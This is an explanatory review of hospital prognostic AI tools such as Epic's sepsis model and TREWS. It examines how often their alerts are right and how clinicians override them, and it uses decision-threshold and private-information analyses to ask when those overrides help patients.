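# How clinicians override prognostic AI tools and whether overrides help patients

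## Hospital risk alerts and the ways clinicians override them

A prognostic tool is software that estimates a patient's chance of a future event, such as death, transfer to intensive care, or sepsis (life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection). Hospitals run these tools on their electronic health record data, and the system alerts staff when a patient's predicted risk crosses a set threshold. Doctors and nurses often override the prediction, meaning they decide to do something other than what it implies. Whether overrides help patients depends largely on how often the alerts are right.

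The tools are common in the United States. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with the health record in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the newest figure, 69 percent in 2025. The difference probably comes from how the two surveys counted rather than from a decline in use. The 2024 figure leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 figure treats them as non-users and also includes tools that run outside the record. In 2025, 57 percent of hospitals had integrated tools. Forecasting risks for inpatients was the most common predictive use that year, at 70 percent of hospitals. Adoption is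 uneven. In 2024, 86 percent of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent ones. The rate was 90 percent among customers of Epic Systems, the largest vendor of health records, and 50 percent among other hospitals.

### From the record to the bedside

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes into hospital with pneumonia. A nurse enters her pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and the laboratory posts her blood count. If the hospital runs the current version of Epic's sepsis model, the software uses 66 features of her record to compute a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how these scores lead to alerts. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability of sepsis. Each health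 system picks its own threshold; Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation. With that threshold, no alert appears when the woman scores 18. Her blood pressure then drops, her next score is 31, and an alert appears, meant to prompt a clinician to consider treating her for sepsis.

Hospital policy determines who receives an alert and what that person must do next. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia, where software converts a single set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. When the score passes the alert threshold, the nurse must assess the patient in person and, depending on the score, notify the doctor, who may review the patient and discuss changes to the care. For the highest scores, staff must call the medical emergency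 team immediately. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts for 116,000 admissions in 2019, and the smaller one had a similar ratio. Some alerts concern patients whose readings are always abnormal, such as people with chronic lung disease and habitually low oxygen, because the score does not account for earlier readings or existing conditions.

Prognostic tools fall into three groups that require different responses from staff. A sepsis alert calls for testing and treatment within hours, including blood cultures, a lactate measurement to check for poor circulation, antibiotics and often intravenous fluids. A deterioration alert, like those in Brisbane or from Epic's Deterioration Index, calls for someone to come to the bedside, sometimes a rapid response team of critical-care staff whom a ward can summon when a patient is getting worse. Mortality predictions are less urgent, and commonly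 prompt a goals-of-care discussion, in which a seriously ill patient talks about what treatment he or she wants. A doctor who doesn't follow the prompt that day because the family has yet to arrive has not really rejected the prediction.

### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the tool flagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 inpatients, 30 will develop sepsis. The tool flags 20 of them, so its sensitivity is 67 percent. It also flags 97 of the 970 who will not, a false-alarm rate of only 10 percent. But just 20 of the 117 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is 17 percent.

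The trouble is the rarity of the event. Move the same tool, with the same sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate, to a unit where 300 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and it produces 200 true alerts and 70 false ones, a predictive value of 74 percent. For sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of patients who have the event:

positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

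When *p* is small, false alarms far outnumber true ones unless *f* is tiny. For half the alerts on the original ward to be true, the tool would have to cut its false alarms from 97 to 20 while still flagging every real case it flags now.

The same effect appears in data on Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, a mortality tool. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists two studies that both used a threshold of 45. Among adults aged 65 and over, 2.7 percent had the predicted outcome, and 22 percent of alerts were correct. Among patients with metastatic cancer, 23 percent had the outcome, and 38 percent of alerts were correct, even though the tool flagged 30 percent of the cancer patients who did not have the outcome, compared with 2 percent of the older adults who did not have it.

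Evaluations usually report the AUC first, which is the probability that the model gives a patient who has the event a higher score than a patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on how common the event is, so a tool that ranks patients very well can still generate mostly false alerts when the event is rare.

A high override rate does not by itself show whether clinicians are using good judgment. At a predictive value of 17 percent, a clinician with perfect foresight would disagree with 83 percent of the alerts, and a clinician who ignored every alert would have a similar override rate. Whether that predictive value is acceptable also depends on what the alert is for. Checking six patients to find the one who is in trouble may be a good use of a nurse's time, but giving all six antibiotics is harder to defend.

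### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospitalizations and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

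*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (Malcom) quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, on the reasons for the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the company had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

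Epic disputed the findings. In a statement reproduced in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That point deserves some weight, because the model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, and they made up about 7 percent of all cases. The argument about thresholds is weaker. A higher threshold reduces false alarms by flagging fewer people, so it cannot lower the share of cases missed, which was already two-thirds at the low threshold, and no choice of threshold changes the AUC. Epic itself told Becker's Hospital Review, about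 a later study, that a threshold several points above the usual one would make alerts less timely.

The second version came out in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Three evaluations of it appeared in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently, with no alerts to staff, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Tuttle and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version without local retraining, using silent scores from 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, in and around Boston.

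| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, main research definition of sepsis | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per hospitalization | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
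| Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | 2 | 0.62 | – | 4% |

The new version is better than the old one, with alerts that were right nearly twice as often at the same sensitivity. But at least 74 percent of the patients it flagged in the four-system comparison did not go on to have sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which the predictive value passed 50 percent. One hospital also cannot simply copy another's threshold, because the score that gave 60 percent sensitivity was 14 at one of the four systems and 37 at another.

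The last two rows of the table come from the same patients. Most evaluations take the highest score from each hospital stay and check whether sepsis followed. By that count, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one. Clinicians, however, see alerts one at a time during a stay. When the researchers checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and when the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely above chance. They attribute this to early false alarms causing later, useful alerts to be muted.

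A correct alert can also be useless if the doctor already suspects sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked this by comparing the timing of the model's scores with the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate. When the model correctly flagged sepsis, it typically did so before the clinicians acted, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site, and its AUC fell only slightly in this analysis. At Mass General Brigham, leaving out scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics made little difference, but leaving out those after the first lactate order cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The four-system study counted a case as sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it excluded untreated cases. Its alerts were also live, and may have prompted some of the orders that later marked a patient as septic.

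Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version of its sepsis model, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second. When Patel and colleagues pooled the published tests of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, an Epic spokesperson replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies had largely examined first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the second version, but the pooled result is still relevant to hospitals that use the first.

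### Four things that count as an override

A clinician dismisses an alert by opening it and marking it as wrong or not applicable. Some systems, such as the sepsis tool TREWS, also let the clinician confirm that the alert is right. Dismissals are the easiest overrides to study because the system records who dismissed the alert, when, and sometimes why.

Non-response covers every alert that nobody answers in the system, and it is much harder to interpret. The nurse may never have seen the alert, or she may have seen it and judged it wrong. She may also have gone straight to the bedside, called the doctor and started treatment without returning to the screen to respond. In that case, the patient received the care the alert was meant to prompt, but the alert is still logged as unanswered.

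In an upward override, the clinician treats a patient as high risk although the tool did not flag them. For example, a nurse might call the rapid response team because a man with a low score looks grey and is answering oddly. This is as much an override as dismissing an alert, but it does not appear in the alert log because there was no alert.

A hospital can also attach a pre-selected order to the prediction, such as a palliative care consultation that goes ahead unless the doctor cancels it. Cancelling the order is then the override. A doctor who does nothing has accepted the order, whereas doing nothing about an ordinary alert counts as not responding.

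Some overrides happen in conversation. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, from early 2026, describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, whose charge nurse told him to give an elderly woman intravenous fluids because of a sepsis flag. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The alert may well have been right about the infection, but Hart overrode the treatment that the protocol attached to it. A record of who clicked what would give a poor account of this override.

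A single "override rate" combines these different decisions, and its value depends on how they are counted. If clinicians confirm 20 of 100 alerts, dismiss 30 and leave 50 unanswered, the override rate is 30 percent when only dismissals count, 60 percent when unanswered alerts are excluded, and 80 percent when unanswered alerts count as overrides. None of these figures includes upward overrides, because all three are calculated only from alerts that fired. The rate also doesn't show why clinicians override alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts overrides by cause: the clinician has information that the software lacks, disagrees on the same facts, has no time, must follow a conflicting protocol, or lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. This scheme is a proposal that grew out of chronic care, but most of these causes could also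 explain why a clinician dismisses a sepsis alert.

### Drug-safety alerts are a different case

In a systematic review quoted by Singh and colleagues, clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of medication alerts, which warn prescribers that an order may clash with another drug, an allergy or a dose limit. This is the most familiar figure in discussions of overrides, and Singh and colleagues note that people usually take it as proof that alerts fail.

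Many of those warnings deserve to be overridden. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of one such system, counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders between August 2019 and June 2020. Reviewers checked the records behind 382 of the alerts and judged 7.3 percent clinically relevant. The sample was skewed towards irrelevant alerts because the researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, but it shows that doctors can override a very high share of alerts and still prescribe sensibly.

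A drug alert interrupts a prescriber who has already decided to act, and overriding it means going ahead with the order. The alert typically applies a fixed rule to that order, and the prescriber can often judge at once whether the rule matters for this patient. A sepsis or mortality alert arrives unprompted and predicts something that has not happened yet. Overriding it usually means not taking a new action, and hours or months may pass before anyone can tell whether the prediction was right. If staff do treat the patient, they may prevent the event and make a correct alert look false. A hospital whose staff dismiss 70 percent of sepsis alerts therefore cannot judge that rate by noting that it falls within the range for drug alerts. It would need to know the predictive value of its own alerts and which patients' alerts were dismissed.

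## When an override can improve on a prediction

Whether a clinician should act on an alert that has a 17 percent chance of being right depends on how much acting would help the patient and what harm or burden it would bring. An override can improve on the prediction in three situations. The clinician may know facts about the patient that the model's inputs lack. She may accept the predicted risk but weigh the benefits and harms of acting differently, for instance because the patient doesn't want intensive care. Or she may see that the model has made an error, as when a loose sensor records a pulse of 180 in a man who is calmly eating breakfast. The causes of overrides that Singh and colleagues list don't establish whether an override was right, since a clinician may override for lack of time and still be right.

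Overrides can also make care worse. After a night of false alarms, a tired nurse may dismiss a real one. Doctors' judgments vary for reasons unrelated to the patient, and some doctors may consistently underrate the risk in certain groups. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews research outside hospitals, which has found both good and bad overrides. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that child-welfare workers tended to override a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. In another study, judges' discretion over pretrial detention widened racial disparities. People can also override too little because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

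### The decision rule

Suppose that acting brings a benefit *B* to a patient who will have the event, and costs *C* to a patient who will not. In a group where a share *p* of patients will have the event, the average gain per patient from acting is

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

Acting on the alert helps the group on average when its risk, *p*, is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the risk is below that threshold, overriding the alert is right. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the formula to papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980, and point out that a clinician doesn't need to know the exact risk, only which side of the threshold it falls on. The loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the risk and the threshold, so mistakes about patients close to the threshold matter little.

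In an invented example, 17 of 100 flagged patients on a ward will deteriorate, and the possible responses are a bedside check and transfer to intensive care. A check does 49 points of good for a patient who is about to deteriorate and otherwise does 1 point of harm through time and lost sleep, so its threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. Transfer does 60 points of good for a patient who needs it. Otherwise it does 20 points of harm, because it exposes the patient to invasive care and takes up a scarce bed, so its threshold is 20/80, or 25 percent. A doctor is worried about 30 of the 100 patients, 12 of whom will deteriorate, and is not worried about the other 70, 5 of whom will deteriorate.

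| Response | Threshold | Gain from acting on all 100 | On the 30 who worry her | On the other 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside check | 2% | +750 | +570 | +180 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 25% | −640 | +360 | −1,000 |

If the alert calls for a transfer, the doctor should override it for the 70 patients whose risk is 7 percent. The override turns a loss of 640 points into a gain of 360. If the alert calls for a bedside check, the same override gives up 180 points. Five of the 70 will deteriorate either way. A committee that reviewed only those five cases would conclude that she was wrong to keep them on the ward, although her decision was right for the group.

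*B* and *C* also differ between patients. For a frail woman who would gain 20 points from intensive care if she deteriorated and lose 30 if she didn't, the threshold is 60 percent. A doctor who keeps her on the ward at a predicted risk of 40 percent isn't disputing the prediction. Guidelines, however, commonly set one threshold for everyone. Dominitz and Manski cite American guidance that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66 percent. The formula gives that threshold when the benefit is about 59 times the harm, so a woman who minds the side effects more should have a higher one. The formula doesn't specify whose weights to use. A doctor who includes her own paperwork in *C* will override more often, and the patient may disagree with that weighting.

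The *p* in the formula is the actual share of similar patients who will have the event. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a hospital would first have to work out how often patients with a given score became septic. Even a model that produces probabilities may be wrong about some types of patient. Dominitz and Manski show that *C* / (*B* + *C*) may then not be the best cut-off for the model's estimates, and that choosing the model and the cut-off together sometimes works better.

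### Broken legs

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. He also gave the standard example of a justified override. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids after noticing the dialysis catheter, had a similar reason for an override.

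According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting broken legs but insisted on judging them by their average performance. The essay calls this a rigged game because, once averages are the standard, the best prediction for everyone with the same recorded data is a single number, which a formula can compute from past rates. That argument holds for a clinician who has only the recorded data, but one who can also see the broken leg will improve her average if she uses that fact well. Meehl's standard is therefore fair to overrides, provided that someone checks whether clinicians' judgments add anything to the recorded data.

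### Testing for private information

Comparing the accuracy of doctors and models does not show whether a doctor's override can improve on a prediction. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Suppose a patient's outcome depends on the recorded data and on something that only the doctor can observe. The model uses the recorded data precisely. The doctor uses both, but crudely, rating each only as good or bad, and her judgment also contains random noise. The model can easily be more accurate overall, even though the doctor's opinion contains information that no model could extract from the recorded data.

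Their test checks whether the clinician's judgment still predicts the outcome among patients who look identical to the model. If *X* stands for the model's inputs, *Y* for the outcome and *Ŷ* for the clinician's prediction, the null hypothesis is that *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent given *X*. The researchers pair patients with the same inputs, flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two clinical decisions, and count the errors again. They repeat this 1,000 times. If the decisions reflect only the recorded data and noise, the shuffled versions should produce about as many errors as the real one. If the real decisions almost always produce fewer errors, the clinicians must be using information outside the recorded data.

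Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. Guidelines suggest patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated the decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

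Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A split of 42 to 2 is very unlikely to be chance. In the 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent home the one who did not. The data don't show how the doctors told these patients apart. The researchers mention blood thinners as one possible explanation. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

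This is good evidence of private information relative to nine inputs. The current Epic sepsis model uses 66 features, and a larger model would already include some of the facts that a short score lacks. Pairing is also harder with so many inputs, because hardly any two patients match. Researchers can instead pair patients who have the same score, but doctors may then pass the test either because they have private information or because they make better use of the data the model already has. Either would justify listening to them, but a better model could replace only the second contribution.

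A more serious problem arises when the clinician's decision changes the outcome. If a nurse correctly judges that a patient is about to deteriorate and gets him treated in time, he does not deteriorate, and her judgment counts as an error. This problem was smaller in the bleeding study because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the urgent procedure, and because the researchers could see which patients came back. With sepsis alerts, by contrast, the person who judges the alert often starts the treatment.

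### Would a higher threshold do as well?

Even when clinicians have information the model lacks, their overrides may help less than raising the alert threshold would. Suppose that 17 of 100 alerts are true, and that staff dismiss 50 alerts and keep 50, including 12 of the true ones. The share of correct alerts rises from 17 to 24 percent. But if a higher threshold would have produced only 50 alerts, 14 of them true, the software alone would have done better and saved staff the work of dismissing the rest. A fair comparison therefore holds the number of patients treated constant.

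The bleeding data allow a rough version of this comparison. In the table, the doctors' specificity is the share of patients without a bad outcome whom they sent home, and the rule's specificity is the share of those same patients who qualified to go home under it.

| Rule for admission | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% |
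| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare the doctors with the score, because it treats a needless admission as being as bad as sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct for 79 percent of patients, compared with 55 percent for the doctors' decisions, but it would have missed 27 percent of the patients who needed care. The doctors admitted 86 percent of patients. At that rate, a mixture of the two lowest cut-offs would have had a sensitivity of about 99 percent and a specificity of about 22 or 23 percent, which the doctors roughly matched. They had information that the score lacked, but their decisions as a whole were hardly better than a threshold, presumably because they also used the recorded facts less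 consistently.

For every 1,000 patients, moving to a cut-off of 2 would have avoided about 110 needless admissions and missed about 8 more people with bad outcomes. On these rounded figures, the doctors' caution makes sense if missing one such patient is worse than about 13 needless admissions. That ratio is a value judgment, so data on who predicts better can't settle disagreements about it.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, used the same patients to find where the doctors' judgment was useful. They divided the patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could not further separate high-risk from low-risk patients. The doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these groups, but adding them to the model reduced the average squared error on 724 held-out patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference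 that could be due to chance. The doctors' judgment added more in one group than in any other. A policy that left only that group to the doctors, and automated the other 86 percent of decisions, would have cut the share of needless admissions among patients without a bad outcome from 77 to 54 percent. Its sensitivity was 97.4 percent, below the 99 percent expected under guidelines. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, likewise found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgment could improve predictions in cases identifiable in advance.

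The most thorough use of the threshold benchmark comes from bail courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial. They compared each judge's rate of missed court dates and new arrests with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. A judge who overrides only because she prefers to release more people would have the same rate as the algorithm, while one who predicts misconduct better would have a lower rate. The researchers could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it using the fact that cases went to strict and lenient judges more or less at random.

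Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode at similar rates, so they could not have been distinguished by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. A doctor might react similarly after dismissing an alert for a patient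 who then died.

These percentages do not carry over to hospitals, because clinicians examine their patients and pursue more than the single legal objective that the study assigns to judges. The medical research that Angelova and colleagues cite is mixed. In one study, most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, did not reflect measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other people did, perhaps because they knew better. In hospitals too, a minority of clinicians may make useful overrides even if the average clinician does not.

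### Models that learn from clinicians' orders

The model often gets part of its information from the clinician, so the two are not fully separate sources. For example, when a doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and a lactate test, the orders enter the health record, and the software raises the patient's score because people with such orders often turn out to have sepsis.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from what staff had ordered and done by the end of the first day. The data came from bills for 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They included demographic and admission details but no vital signs, test results or notes. The model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that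 used the full record. For a long stay the figures were 0.82 and 0.86, and for readmission within 30 days they were 0.71 and 0.77. The comparison is loose because the full-record model came from only two hospitals. Bills also reflect how ill a patient is, not only what the doctor suspects. Still, a model can evidently rank patients' risk well without vital signs or test results.

The timing of a test can be more informative than its result. The researchers cite earlier work in which patients with abnormal white blood cell counts survived longer, on average, than patients whose counts were normal but came from tests at unusual hours. A doctor who orders a blood count in the middle of the night is usually worried. The researchers also describe how a test order can mislead a model. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The result is normal and she rules the condition out,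 but the model still rates the patient as high risk because she ordered the test. She would be right to override it, since the high score comes from her own earlier suspicion.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first Epic sepsis model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020. The AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, with only scores that also came before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, cultures or lactate. Sensitivity fell from 79 to 38 to 20 percent. Some of the drop may be due to shorter records early in a stay. But in 85 percent of sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so for most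 patients the model's useful scores came when someone was already looking into the problem.

The second version looks much better on this point. The same kind of restriction made little difference at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. They suggest that the first version performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. The larger drop after the first lactate order in Massachusetts is less reassuring, but hospitals that still run the first version have more reason to worry.

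In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from ordinary data leakage, in which a model gets information from the future, such as a discharge code. A lactate order is already in the record when the software computes the score, so a check for leakage won't detect the problem. Removing orders from the inputs may not solve it, because a worried nurse also measures blood pressure more often. The paper is an argument and reports no new data. Yang, Jiao and colleagues propose that before deploying a model, a hospital should ask whether the information behind the model's performance exists when staff most need help, and whether anyone has shown that the model still performs well when that information changes, for instance at a hospital that orders fewer tests.

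In their appendix, Yang and colleagues describe a model that has a perfect AUC but adds nothing to the doctor's judgment. A doctor becomes concerned about exactly those patients who will have a complication, and records an action for each. An hour later, the model uses those records to issue alerts. Its AUC is 1, and the alerts may come days before the complication, but they all come after the doctor's concern. Yang and colleagues also prove that if clinicians' actions carry no information about the outcome beyond the clinicians' own assessment and the model's other inputs, then a score computed from the actions and other inputs adds nothing for someone who already has the assessment and those other inputs. A hospital would have to investigate whether this condition holds for a real product.

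This affects how a doctor should interpret a tool's agreement with her. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of sepsis and orders a lactate test, and then receives an alert from a tool that flags 67 percent of septic patients and 10 percent of others. If the alert rests on evidence unrelated to her own reasons for suspicion, she should raise her estimate to about 63 percent. If the alert fired only because she ordered the test, she should leave her estimate at 20 percent. Similarly, a low score for a patient nobody has tested may mean only that nobody has become suspicious yet. A nurse who is worried about such a patient should not dismiss her concern because of the score.

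A score that already includes the doctors' suspicions also complicates the test for private information. When researchers compare patients with the same score, they remove part of the doctors' knowledge before they measure it, so the test will understate what clinicians contribute.

### The risk of one patient

Even a model without these problems would provide little information about a particular person. It estimates the share of patients with the same recorded characteristics who have the event, and each person belongs to many such groups. A 70-year-old woman with pneumonia may have one risk among people of her age, another among people with her blood pressure, and a third among people with both. No single number is therefore her true individual risk, which statisticians call the reference class problem.

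In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much a patient's estimated risk depends on the choice of model. They built models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying reasonable choices such as the type of algorithm, how the tumour was measured, how missing values were handled and which hospital supplied the data. They trained each of the 594 resulting combinations on 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. The models performed similarly well overall, with an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but their estimates for individual patients varied widely. Even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95 percent of a patient's estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient.

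Larger samples reduced the disagreement between models but did not eliminate it. When the researchers varied only the random sample, increasing it from 400 to 10,000 training patients shrank the average span of a patient's estimates from 22 points to 4. When they varied the other choices too, an average of 11 percent of models still put a patient on the opposite side of the 10 percent treatment threshold from the majority. The larger samples were synthetic. Malignancy was also common among these patients, at 37 percent, which widens the spans. Estimates for a rarer event would lie closer together, although they could still fall on both sides of a low threshold.

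A doctor who disagrees with the hospital's model about one patient may therefore be agreeing with another model that is just as good. Her estimate is uncertain too, so this isn't a reason to trust her over the software. Barreñada and colleagues also argue that a model can be worth using if it improves decisions across a population. This uncertainty means one patient's outcome can rarely show whether an override was right. Of the 70 patients whom the doctor in the earlier example kept out of intensive care, 5 deteriorated, which put their risk below the 25 percent threshold and made her decision sound. If 20 had deteriorated, their risk would have been above the threshold, and she should have followed the alert.

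## Alert records: how often clinicians override, and for which patients

To judge overrides across many patients, researchers need a system that logs clinicians' responses and a way to establish afterwards which patients had the condition. The sepsis tool TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) provides both. Johns Hopkins introduced it at five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, D.C., between April 2018 and May 2019. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) analysed its records up to March 2020 in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*. Two of the researchers and the university have a financial stake in the tool through a licence with the company Bayesian Health.

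### What TREWS logged

A TREWS alert is an icon in the clinician's patient list that doesn't interrupt their work. A doctor or advanced practice provider who clicks on it sees why the alert fired, the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and which sepsis treatments have started. The page also has an optional question about whether the clinician believes the patient has sepsis now. A nurse can also look at the alert first and pass it on.

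The software screened 469,419 hospital encounters and flagged 31,591, including 82 percent of the encounters that the researchers later classed as sepsis. Clinicians answered 89 percent of the alerts, 53 percent within an hour, and confirmed 38 percent of those they answered. The totals in the table come from the study, and the other figures are calculated from them by subtraction.

| Clinician's response | Sepsis | No sepsis | All alerts | Share with sepsis |
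|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 | 50.6% |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 | 12.6% |
| Never answered | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 | 12.8% |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 | 25.4% |

Clinicians could evidently tell many true alerts from false ones. They confirmed 71 percent of the alerts they answered for patients with sepsis and 25 percent of those they answered for patients without it. They also leaned towards confirming, as they dismissed 62 percent of the alerts they answered although 73 percent were false. They confirmed more than two false alerts for every true one they dismissed, which is a sensible balance if missing sepsis does more harm than treating someone who doesn't have it.

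These results don't establish that the clinicians knew anything beyond the software's estimate. The page where they answered showed the estimated probability of sepsis, so a clinician who simply confirmed the alerts with high probabilities would also appear to judge patients well in this table. The study didn't compare confirmed and dismissed patients with the same score.

The 2,215 dismissals of patients with sepsis were not all mistakes either. Clinicians responding to TREWS assessed the patient's condition at that moment, whereas the researchers classified the whole encounter. A doctor who ruled out sepsis on Monday in a patient who became septic on Wednesday was right, but the table lists her dismissal as an error.

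Of the alerts that clinicians dismissed within an hour, 11 percent concerned patients with sepsis, compared with 21 percent of those they dismissed after more than six hours. This suggests that the quickest dismissals were not the careless ones. Clinicians probably settled the easy cases first. Patients whose alerts they dismissed later may also have been in hospital longer, with more time to become septic.

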